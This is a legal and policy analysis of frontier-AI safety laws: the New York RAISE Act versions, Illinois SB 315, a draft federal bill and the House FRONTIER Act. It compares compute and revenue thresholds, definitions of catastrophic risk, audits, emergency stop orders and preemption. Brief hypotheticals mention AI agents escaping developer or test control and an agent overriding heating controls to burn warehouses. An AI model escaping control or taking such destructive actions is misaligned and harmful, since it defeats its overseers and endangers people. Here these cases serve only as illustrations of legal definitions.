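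In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her objection applies more to the bill's duties than to its scope, which was defined in exact dollar amounts. The bill required developers to put in place "appropriate safeguards" against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from releasing a model that created such a risk. The amendments removed both duties.

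### The two versions of the RAISE Act

The table compares the text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the Senate's replacement, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Element | Passed in June 2025 | As amended, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | The same, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
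| Training cost | More than $100 million | No test |
| Distilled models | Frontier models if the compute cost exceeds $5 million | No clause |
| Company | Over $100 million spent on compute to train frontier models | Basic duties for all frontier developers, full duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Casualties | 100 or more people | More than 50 people |
| Financial harm | At least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
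| "Single incident" | No such condition | Same condition as in California |
| Rulemaking power | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The company test in the June version required a company to have spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. Unless it was distilled, a model had to cost more than $100 million to count as a frontier model, so any company that had trained one already met the test. The test mattered only for a company that had distilled models and never trained a large one.

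The amended version covers more companies but imposes fewer duties on the smaller ones. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations for $60 million would have had no duties under the June text. From 2027 it must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it needs a safety framework only if its revenue passes $500 million.

New York's law kept some features that California's lacks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also file a statement every two years that identifies their principal owners, and pay a share of what the state spends to administer the law.

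### What happened to distilled models

The June text defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The bill as first introduced in the New York State Senate covered any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of cost. Legislators then added the $5 million floor, which kept students and hobbyists out of the bill's scope.

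Suppose a developer distils a frontier model into one with 70 billion parameters, using 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, this run costs $6.3 million, and the June text would have covered the model. The amended text does not, because the run uses about a sixteenth of the threshold compute. The June text would also have stopped covering the same run once the price of computing halved, because the run would then have cost $3.15 million, which is below the floor.

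The clause was also narrow, in practice covering only the small versions that large developers make of their own models. A rival that copied a frontier model's answers for $6.3 million would have trained a frontier model under the bill's definition, but it would have had no duties, because only a company that had spent $100 million on such models counted as a large developer. Even a large developer could have argued that its small model was noticeably weaker than the original and therefore lacked "similar or equivalent capabilities".

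Without the clause, two small models with the same abilities, derived from the same large model, could have different legal positions depending on how developers made them. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado lists several ways besides distillation to derive a cheap model from an expensive one, including pruning, which deletes parameters, and quantization, which stores them less precisely. Both alter an existing model. The amended act counts the original training run when a developer materially modifies a "preceding foundation model", so a pruned frontier model probably remains a frontier model. A distilled model usually starts with new parameters, so the large model's training probably does not count.

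*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the teacher models used for distillation. It also warns that developers could game a threshold that ignores discarded branches of training or counts only the end-to-end run. New York's June text was open to this, since it counted only the cost of the "final training run". The amended text no longer uses a cost threshold, but it doesn't mention failed or abandoned runs.

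### A lower casualty figure and a narrower list

The amendments replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". This broadened the definition by halving the number of casualties required, but narrowed it by requiring that all the harm arise from a single incident. Under the June text, 400,000 thefts by one unattended agent would have met the damage threshold if they totaled at least $1 billion, whether they counted as one incident or many.

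The range of crimes also became narrower. The June text covered a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime under New York's penal law, if the crime required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It would have covered an agent that burned down warehouses by overriding their heating controls. The amended act names murder, assault, extortion, theft and cyberattacks, but not arson. However, it adds a model's escape from the control of its developer or user, which need not involve a crime.

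The incidents that developers must report changed even more. Under the June text, the theft of a model's weights was a reportable "safety incident" if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act requires developers to report such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The June text was therefore better for a state that wants to know about a stolen model before somebody uses it.

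Davis Wright Tremaine calls the financial department's rulemaking authority broad. The office may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed" and may consider further reporting requirements, such as what a developer must disclose after an incident. It could probably also explain how to count operations or revenue. However, the act does not expressly give the office power to change the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds or the casualty figure. From 2028 the office must publish an annual report with any updates it recommends, so New York's legislature, like California's, keeps control of the numbers.

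### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois became the third state with such a law and went further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit. The House approved the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate approved it 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

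Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. The act's definition of "catastrophic risk" has the same casualty and damage figures, list of conduct and exclusions as theirs, and its thresholds for models and companies are also the same. One small difference is that California and New York cover a developer that "intends to use" enough computation to reach the threshold, while Illinois left those words out. A developer partway through a large training run could therefore argue that it is not yet a frontier developer in Illinois.

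(A separate Illinois bill, SB 3261, is easy to confuse with this one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* uses similar definitions of frontier models and catastrophic risk, but it also regulates chatbots that children are likely to use.)

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large frontier developers don't need a safety framework or an audit until 2028. A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before it needs an audit. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

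The law firm Akerman compares this approach to federal securities law because the audit checks whether developers follow their own stated protocols, and Illinois does not judge which models are good or bad. The statute requires a slightly wider audit, which covers compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the transparency reports and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

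An auditor can do much of this work without interpreting the definitions. If the company promises in its framework to run a test before each release, the auditor can check whether it did. But the framework has to cover all of the company's frontier models, so the auditor also needs to know which models qualify. Suppose the company reports that one model took 9.6 × 10^25 operations and leaves it out of the framework. If that figure excludes a failed stretch of training that used another 6 × 10^24, the total might be 1.02 × 10^26. The act does not settle whether the failed stretch counts, and it requires auditors only to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which were not written for counting arithmetic operations.

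The risk definition puts a similar burden on the auditor. If a company read "single incident" narrowly and left dispersed fraud out of its assessments, the auditor would have to decide whether the omission was a material deviation or a reasonable reading of the statute, perhaps years before a court considered the phrase. Private auditors may therefore be the first outsiders to interpret "catastrophic risk". The company chooses and pays them, which gives it some influence over the interpretation even if everyone follows the conflict-of-interest rules.

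### The argument for regulating large developers

All three state laws add a company threshold to a model threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue instead that features of the company should decide whether a frontier AI law applies, and they suggest annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, as the trigger. Such a law could still require tests of particular models, but as part of a wider set of rules about how the company behaves.

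They mainly argue that features of models go out of date quickly. They accept that laws often need proxies and object only to this one. Their example is OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024 and trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding, and improved further when given more time to compute an answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models in those fields, although SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A few months later, the small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

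Counting the compute is also becoming harder. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, the usual view was that pre-training took about 99 per cent of the total. By mid-2025, observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent and expected the share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a statute would have to answer:

- If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice?
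- If a model keeps learning after release, does the computation used to run it count as training?
- If a covered model discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a powerful model below the threshold, does the law cover the new model too?

They claim only that each of these questions has several plausible answers and that the law must specify one clearly. States that use the same words may settle on different answers, so a model could count as frontier in one state and not in another. New York's new office could create such a difference by publishing a rule on failed runs that Illinois and California did not follow.

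A second argument for defining the company is that some dangers arise outside any single model. A modern AI system may combine several models with other software and hardware, and its abilities depend partly on that combination and on the computing power behind it. Some risks come from the company's own failures, such as not protecting a secret training method or not noticing an employee sabotaging a safety system. A law about the company can deal with such failures directly.

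The third argument is that American law already often regulates companies instead of products where risky products change quickly, especially in finance and insurance. This precedent supports the claim that such a system can work for AI, but it is less helpful for deciding which companies to regulate. A bank's size is a fair guide to the damage its failure would do, because a larger bank has more depositors and lenders who could lose money. An AI company's size is a poorer guide to the damage an outsider could do with one of its models.

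*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) turned the idea into a draft federal statute. Developers would have to publish a safety framework if they and their affiliates had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the preceding 36 months. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce this requirement. The draft would also bar states for three years from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including the disclosure of safety assessments.

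The draft defines catastrophic risk using thresholds of more than 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the definition applies to any foundation model. A covered company must state in its framework which models it leaves out and why they cannot pose a material catastrophic risk. It would therefore have to justify leaving out a small distilled model with dangerous abilities. Under the three state laws, the framework duty doesn't cover that model because it used too little compute, and the company doesn't have to explain why it left the model out.

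### Objections to a company threshold

The most serious objection to a company test is that a small company can build a dangerous model. California's expert advisers made this point about DeepSeek, and distillation strengthens it by letting a small company acquire abilities that a large one paid to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan would combine a company test with rules about models and uses, which would play a smaller role. They note that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal.

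They also think a frontier law should, at least for now, mainly help the public and officials understand new risks. Five to ten American firms spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars building the most advanced systems, so new dangers will probably appear in those systems first. This reasoning suits a disclosure law, but it would be a poor basis for a law meant to keep dangerous models off the market, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous even if a larger company built a similar one first.

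Bommasani and colleagues also raised the opposite problem, that a law could cover a rich company whose AI work is small or harmless. This rarely matters under the state laws, because such a company would also have to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Ball's draft addresses the problem by counting only spending on frontier AI and excluding general overhead.

That solution brings back some of the vagueness that a dollar figure was supposed to avoid. The draft defines frontier research as work that aims to build systems that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of typical human cognition. A carmaker that spends $1.5 billion on self-driving software is probably outside the definition. If the same team is also training a general assistant for drivers, the carmaker's accountants must decide which salaries and computers are "predominantly attributable"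 to frontier work. Auditors make comparable judgements about research budgets for other purposes, so the task is manageable, but companies would have an incentive to classify frontier spending as something else.

Companies can also divide themselves. The state laws count the combined revenue of all affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but don't specify how much ownership amounts to control. Under Ball's draft, control means holding 25 per cent of voting interests, the right to appoint most of the board or any other "controlling influence". If five investors each hold 20 per cent of a new laboratory and none has a controlling influence, none of their revenue or spending counts towards the laboratory's total. The laboratory would still meet a spending test once it had spent $1 billion itself, but it might not meet a revenue test for years.

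The amended RAISE Act leaves a gap when a developer sells a frontier model. Under the June version, a buyer that received all of the developer's rights in the model became the large developer. The amended version omits this rule and defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A company that buys a finished model and trains nothing therefore seems to have no duties as a frontier developer, while the seller keeps that status despite no longer controlling the model. In Illinois, SB 3261 contains a transfer clause, but SB 315 does not.

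Finally, fixed dollar amounts become outdated. With inflation at 3 per cent a year, $500 million would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. Growth would have a faster effect, since a company with $100 million in revenue that doubled its sales every year would pass the threshold in the third year. Spending thresholds have the same weakness. If ordinary software companies came to spend $350 million a year on general-purpose models, they would pass Ball's threshold within three years.

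Compute thresholds are likely to go out of date sooner. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies should grow more slowly, because each can release several models. More fundamentally, Ball and Ramakrishnan object that compute no longer tracks capability, so a new compute threshold would not fix the problem. Legislators can update a spending threshold more easily, because they can raise the amount without reconsidering what to count.

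A spending threshold also gives much later notice than a compute threshold, because spending is slow to show up in the accounts. Under Ball's draft, a newly covered company must publish its framework within 120 days of the first audited financial statements showing that it has passed the threshold. If it passes $1 billion in February 2027 and its auditors sign the 2027 accounts in March 2028, the framework is due in July 2028. By then the company may have released several models.

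### One firm under each law

A hypothetical firm releases a model in all three states in February 2027. Training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cost $120 million at cloud prices. The firm had $100 million in revenue in 2026 and has no affiliates. Its audited accounts show that it has spent $1.1 billion of investors' money on frontier research over the past three years.

| Law or draft | The firm's status | Main duties | Penalties under that law |
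|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, not large | Transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | None |
| New York, June 2025 text | Large developer | Safety protocol, incident reports within 72 hours, no release at unreasonable risk | Up to $10 million for a first violation |
| New York, as amended | Frontier developer, not large | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | None |
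| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer, not large | As in amended New York, with no audit | None |
| Ball's draft | Covered developer | Safety framework | Federal Trade Commission remedies, including civil penalties |

The June 2025 text was by far the strictest of the state laws for this firm, but only because of the price of computing. If the same run had cost $95 million, the firm would have had no duties under that text.

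New York and Illinois copied California's limit on penalties, so in all three states the firm has duties without penalties.

Suppose a company with $450 million in annual revenue takes control of the firm in late 2027, and neither company's revenue has changed. Their combined revenue is $550 million, so from January 2028 the firm is a large frontier developer in all three states, even though its model and the model's dangers are the same. It needs a safety framework, faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, and in Illinois must arrange an audit once its 90 days have passed.

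If the firm had stopped training at 9 × 10^25 operations and had no other frontier model, none of the three state laws would apply to it, even after the takeover. Ball's draft would still require a framework, because the firm would have spent the same amount on research.

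## The FRONTIER Act and competing federal bills

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The most detailed attempt is a July 2026 House bill. It takes most of its definitions from California but attaches much heavier consequences to them. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could stop a company from training, selling or using a model, and states could no longer impose their own reporting rules on developers.

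The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The part on frontier safety became the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act.

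### The model test and the three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the sponsors' text dated July 22, treats a foundation model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. As in California, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification".

The term "substantial modification" complicates the count of training operations, because the bill defines it separately as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. Its examples include releasing the weights and adding a feature, which use almost no training compute. Suppose a developer takes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and trains it on new text for another 3 × 10^25. The developer could argue that the extra operations don't count because the new training is neither fine-tuning nor a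 change in deployment, so the total stays below the threshold. The argument is weak, because a definition about deployment makes little sense in a sentence about counting operations. The Commerce Department might settle the point in the criteria for substantial modifications, which it would have to publish within 180 days.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it. The financial thresholds include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

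| Tier | Test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Transparency report for each new model, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, annual audit, registration, regular reports on risks from internal use |
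| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed "independent verification organization" |

The June draft set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July version relies mainly on spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan had urged. The hypothetical firm that was not subject to the main duties in all three states, with $100 million in revenue and $1.1 billion in research spending, would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill. It would need a framework and an auditor, and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Those penalties would apply even to developers in the lowest tier, whereas the states' penalties apply only to large developers.

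The remaining revenue condition is harder to justify. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion of investors' money and sold nothing stays in the lowest tier, even though the main advantage of a spending test is that it can cover such laboratories. At the other extreme, an electronics company with $80 billion in annual sales that has spent $800 million on AI in three years is a large developer under California law but not under the bill.

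Spending on any kind of AI development counts, including security and evaluation. Accountants would not have to separate frontier research from the rest, as they would under Ball's draft. But once a carmaker had trained a single frontier model, its spending on self-driving software would also count toward the threshold for the large tier. The bill also tests each company's status on the first day of every month, without waiting for audited accounts. A company that passed $1 billion in February 2027 would qualify on March 1 and, if the framework duty was already in force, would have to publish its framework by the end of May. Ball's draft would give it until July 2028.

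### How "catastrophic risk" departs from SB 53

The federal definition keeps California's casualty and damage figures, its "single incident" condition and its three exclusions. The main change is to the item on weapons. SB 53 covers expert-level assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons and replaces the expert-level requirement with a requirement that the assistance be "not publicly available".

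Adding cyber weapons to the federal definition partly fills a gap in California's law, which doesn't cover a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital network but approves each step himself. If the model wrote the malicious program, the federal definition could cover the resulting deaths, because the model would have helped to develop a cyber weapon. But the bill doesn't define a cyber weapon. A program that destroys patient records probably qualifies, but a convincing email that tricks a nurse into revealing her password probably doesn't, even if the attacker needed nothing else.

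Under the new test for assistance, a regulator does not have to prove how good the help was, but the test is unclear for models that anyone can use. A company that sells access to its model for $20 a month might argue that everything the model can explain is publicly available. This reading would defeat the purpose of the item. It also fits poorly with the exclusions, which cover risks from public information only if the information is also accessible from a source other than a foundation model. A court would probably apply the same idea to assistance, though the two provisions are worded differently.

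### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

The bill adds a standard that none of the state laws contains. Verifiers must judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. They must consider the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and carries a 1 per cent annual chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is:

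0.01 × 10,000 × $10 million = $1 billion a year

The benefits are twenty times as large, so the mitigation is acceptable. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would cut the chance of an attack to 0.1 per cent and save 90 expected lives a year. The definition does not require the developer to install it, because the model already passes. A weaker model with the same dangers but only $500 million in benefits would fail, so the definition lets developers leave more danger in place when a model is more useful.

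A better test would be whether the benefits of each additional safeguard outweigh its drawbacks. Regulators weigh total benefits against total risks when they approve medicines, and they accept serious side effects in a drug that saves lives, but a patient usually receives both the benefit and the risk of a drug, while the people an attacker kills may never have used the model. The bill also doesn't specify what to compare the model with. If three rivals sell nearly the same product, a fourth adds little benefit, so a verifier who compared the model with those rivals would demand much stronger safeguards than one who compared it with having no AI at all.

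Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this system of independent verifiers, sees the open wording as an advantage. It argues that the technology changes too quickly for Congress to set a testing method in statute, and that competing verifiers will improve their methods because the government can revoke their licences. Under the bill, a verifier can indeed lose its licence if models it has assessed fall short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to correct it. However, a developer chooses its verifier, and could easily base that choice on how generously each one estimates benefits.

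The standard has little direct force in the July text. A very large developer must respond in writing to its verifier's recommendations, and it breaks the law if it denies the verifier access or misleads the government. But it does not appear to face a penalty for rejecting the recommendations. Fathom wants officials to be able to push companies to close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that revisions Trahan outlined on November 19 would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Those officials would need a much clearer explanation of how to count benefits than the July definition provides.

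### "Imminent catastrophic risk" and the power to stop a model

The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, its deployment or the company's own use of it if he finds that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is the bill's strongest power, and it depends on the bill's shortest risk definition, "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

The definition uses "imminent" to describe the risk and does not specify when the harm would happen. If a model creates a one in 1,000 chance that somebody will poison a city's water within five years, the risk exists today even though the harm may be years away. Read literally, the definition would make every catastrophic risk imminent as soon as it arises, so the word "imminent" would add nothing. A narrower reading would keep the word's ordinary meaning and require the harm to be close in time.

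The narrower reading fits the rest of the provision better. The bill allows the Secretary to skip advance notice only when the "imminence" of the risk rules it out, which implies that imminence is a matter of time. A practical argument for the broader reading is that a company cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them, so an official who waits until an attack is close may act too late. The text is ambiguous enough that a Secretary could adopt either reading.

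He could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making a full finding. The order would take effect when he served it on the company. The table shows the latest dates if the company asks for a hearing on the last possible day.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
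| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

The provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary rules on the hearing request, so a quick ruling shortens the sequence. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. He cannot issue a second provisional order against similar conduct unless the facts are materially different.

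At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase or specify how likely the catastrophe must be. The Secretary's department conducts the hearing, and no court may review a provisional order until there is a final one, unless the company claims that the law is unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose the use of its main product for six weeks before any judge considered whether the risk was imminent.

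After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington. Suing does not suspend the order, and the judge may set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The judge would ask whether the Secretary's conclusion was reasonable, which is easier for the government to satisfy than a test of whether it was right. A draft bill from Anthropic, dated October 2026, would instead have a judge decide whether there was an "imminent enumerated risk". This would give the company an independent decision, but the judge would have to learn the technical facts during the emergency.

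A company that disobeys an order faces penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys one could go to prison for up to ten years.

Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act leaves unclear whether an unfinished model already counts as a frontier model. In California, this mostly affects when a company must start filing reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could determine whether the government may halt a training run that has not yet passed 10^26 operations.

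An emergency order covers more than frontier models. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it extends to fine-tuned, pruned and quantized versions of the model it names, and to any later model trained "in substantial part" on that model's outputs. It would therefore cover a small distilled model trained with only 6 × 10^24 operations, far too few to bring it under the bill's ordinary duties. But the order binds only the company, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so a rival that had independently collected the model's answers could go on training its copy.

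The emergency section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A broad reading of "imminent" would therefore shift more power from other officials to the Commerce Secretary. To use an older law against a model that might help with a biological attack, an official would have to show some other reason for acting.

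### Thresholds that officials may only raise

Section 3(f) lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary must set them where they best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, and must consider algorithmic efficiency, hardware efficiency, the cost of training, inflation and the effect on companies.

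Several of these factors can justify a higher threshold, but algorithmic efficiency usually points the other way. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, as the Reason Foundation estimates, then after four years a developer could match a 10^26 model with an eighth of the compute:

10^26 ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

The Under Secretary would have to take this into account but could respond only by leaving the threshold unchanged. His review, due at least every two years, is limited to whether an increase is warranted.

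The limit sensibly assures companies outside the law that only Congress can bring them into it. The supercomputer controls also suggest that officials will face steady pressure to raise the threshold, which the bill lets them do without an amendment. But the limit makes it hard to correct an increase that goes too far. Suppose the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and evaluators then found that a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations was dangerous. It is unclear whether he could go back to 10^26. Agencies can normally repeal their own regulations, and a repeal would restore the figure in the statute, but a company could argue that the bill authorises him to "increase" the threshold and that a repeal lowers it.

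He cannot replace training compute with another metric or change any part of the definition of "catastrophic risk". Any increase requires public notice and comment, and cannot take effect until at least 180 days afterward.

In the sponsors' text, section 3(f) refers to the thresholds in "subsections" (l), (o) and (v) of section 2, but section 2 numbers its definitions from 1 to 22. The letters match the order of the definitions, so l, the twelfth letter, corresponds to the twelfth definition, "frontier model". A court could easily work out which definition each letter meant.

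### Other ways for Congress to keep control

Two Senate bills give Congress more control over updates to definitions. Under the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, S. 5616, the Secretary of Commerce would only have recommended new definitions. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put an official's new definition into effect once Congress approved it by joint resolution.

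Like an ordinary bill, a joint resolution needs a majority in both chambers and the President's signature. Its advantage over a recommendation is that Congress votes on finished wording written by specialists. Unless the law also guarantees a prompt vote, a committee can delay the resolution for years.

The practical difference between the arrangements lies in what happens if Congress does nothing, which is its usual response to technical questions.

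| Arrangement | Who proposes a change | Result if Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Secretary of Commerce | The old definition stays |
| Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | An official | The old definition stays |
| Supercomputer notification level (1998 act) | President | The new level applies after a waiting period |
| FRONTIER Act, section 3(f) | Under Secretary of Commerce | The higher threshold takes effect |

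Congress could still cancel an increase under the FRONTIER Act, because the Congressional Review Act lets it disapprove agency rules by joint resolution. But the President could veto the resolution, and the rule would usually come from his own administration.

None of these arrangements works well for both kinds of error. Requiring approval protects companies from officials who want to cover more of them, but it also keeps in place a threshold that has become too low. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise a threshold that is too low but leaves it to Congress to lower one that is too high. A legislature more worried about missing dangerous models could do the reverse, letting officials lower the threshold at once but requiring a vote before they raise it.

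### Risk definitions that protect companies

A broader definition of risk usually gives companies more duties, but it can also give them more legal protection. The amendment that Representative Bob Latta submitted to the House Rules Committee would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". A broader definition of that term would let competitors discuss more dangers with one another under the exemption.

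If the definition is narrow, lawyers may tell two laboratories not to discuss a flaw that let their agents escape from a test, and both companies could repeat the same mistake. If it is very broad, the laboratories might also exchange release dates and describe the conversation as a matter of security. The amendment partly addresses this abuse by withholding the exemption, even after the companies have begun talking, if the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission determines that they are not acting in good faith or are unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts. Private parties can also still sue over violations that the exemption does not cover.

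The FRONTIER Act would similarly protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over losses that result from the catastrophic risk of a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Adding cyber weapons to the definition of "catastrophic risk" therefore expands both the risks developers must assess and the losses for which verifiers cannot be sued. If a verifier knowingly approved worthless safeguards and the model then helped attackers destroy $2 billion of data without hurting anyone, the data's owners could not sue the verifier.

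### What would happen to the states' definitions

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of this preemption.

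The word "new" makes the clause less certain than the summary suggests. It might mean only obligations that states create after the federal law, in which case California could keep enforcing SB 53. It might also mean any obligation that the federal law does not impose. The clause bans states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which favours the sponsors' broader reading, but California would have a reasonable argument for the narrower one.

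If the sponsors are right, a company could have fewer duties even though Congress had not decided that it was safe. SB 53 requires the electronics company with $80 billion in sales to publish a safety framework. Because the company has spent less than $1 billion on AI, the federal bill would not require a framework, and California could no longer require one.

Smaller models may fall outside the bill's clauses on disclosure and auditing. Those clauses apply to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks from frontier models. Read literally, they leave a state free to require disclosures about a small biology model. If the Under Secretary later raised the threshold to 10^27, states might also regain the power to regulate models between the old and new thresholds. A company would argue that the clauses say "an AI model", not "a frontier AI model", so Congress must have meant them to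 cover all AI models.

The clause on incident reports leaves states much less room to regulate because it covers safety or security incidents involving any AI model. A state could not require the developer of a small medical chatbot to report dangerous failures, even though the FRONTIER Act itself would not require those reports.

States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, would probably survive. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue for the federal penalties, so they would enforce a definition that their legislatures could not change.

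Utah's failed HB 286 illustrates which state rules the FRONTIER Act would block. The bill used the same 10^26 threshold as the FRONTIER Act and placed its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would block HB 286's public safety plans and 15-day deadline for incident reports, but its child protection plans for popular chatbots could stay. HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent and died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

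Companies that operate nationwide want to avoid a different definition in each state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a December panel that states could define AI products differently and leave developers unsure which rules apply, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The concern is reasonable in general but weaker for frontier models, since California, New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definitions without action by Congress. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and that courts could resolve direct conflicts as they usually do.

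Opponents are more concerned about speed. When the June draft appeared, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called tying states' hands "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, also objected. That draft would have preempted state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the December panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects than the draft, but its preemption would last until Congress repealed it.

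Trahan's November outline would change the clause to "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Deadlines are easy to compare. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline, and New York's is the same as the federal one.

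Definitions are much harder to rank. SB 53 covers the electronics company and the federal bill doesn't, but the federal bill covers help with cyber weapons and SB 53 mostly doesn't. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time. If it compared them one provision at a time, it might combine California's list of companies with the federal list of dangers, creating a rule that no legislature had passed.

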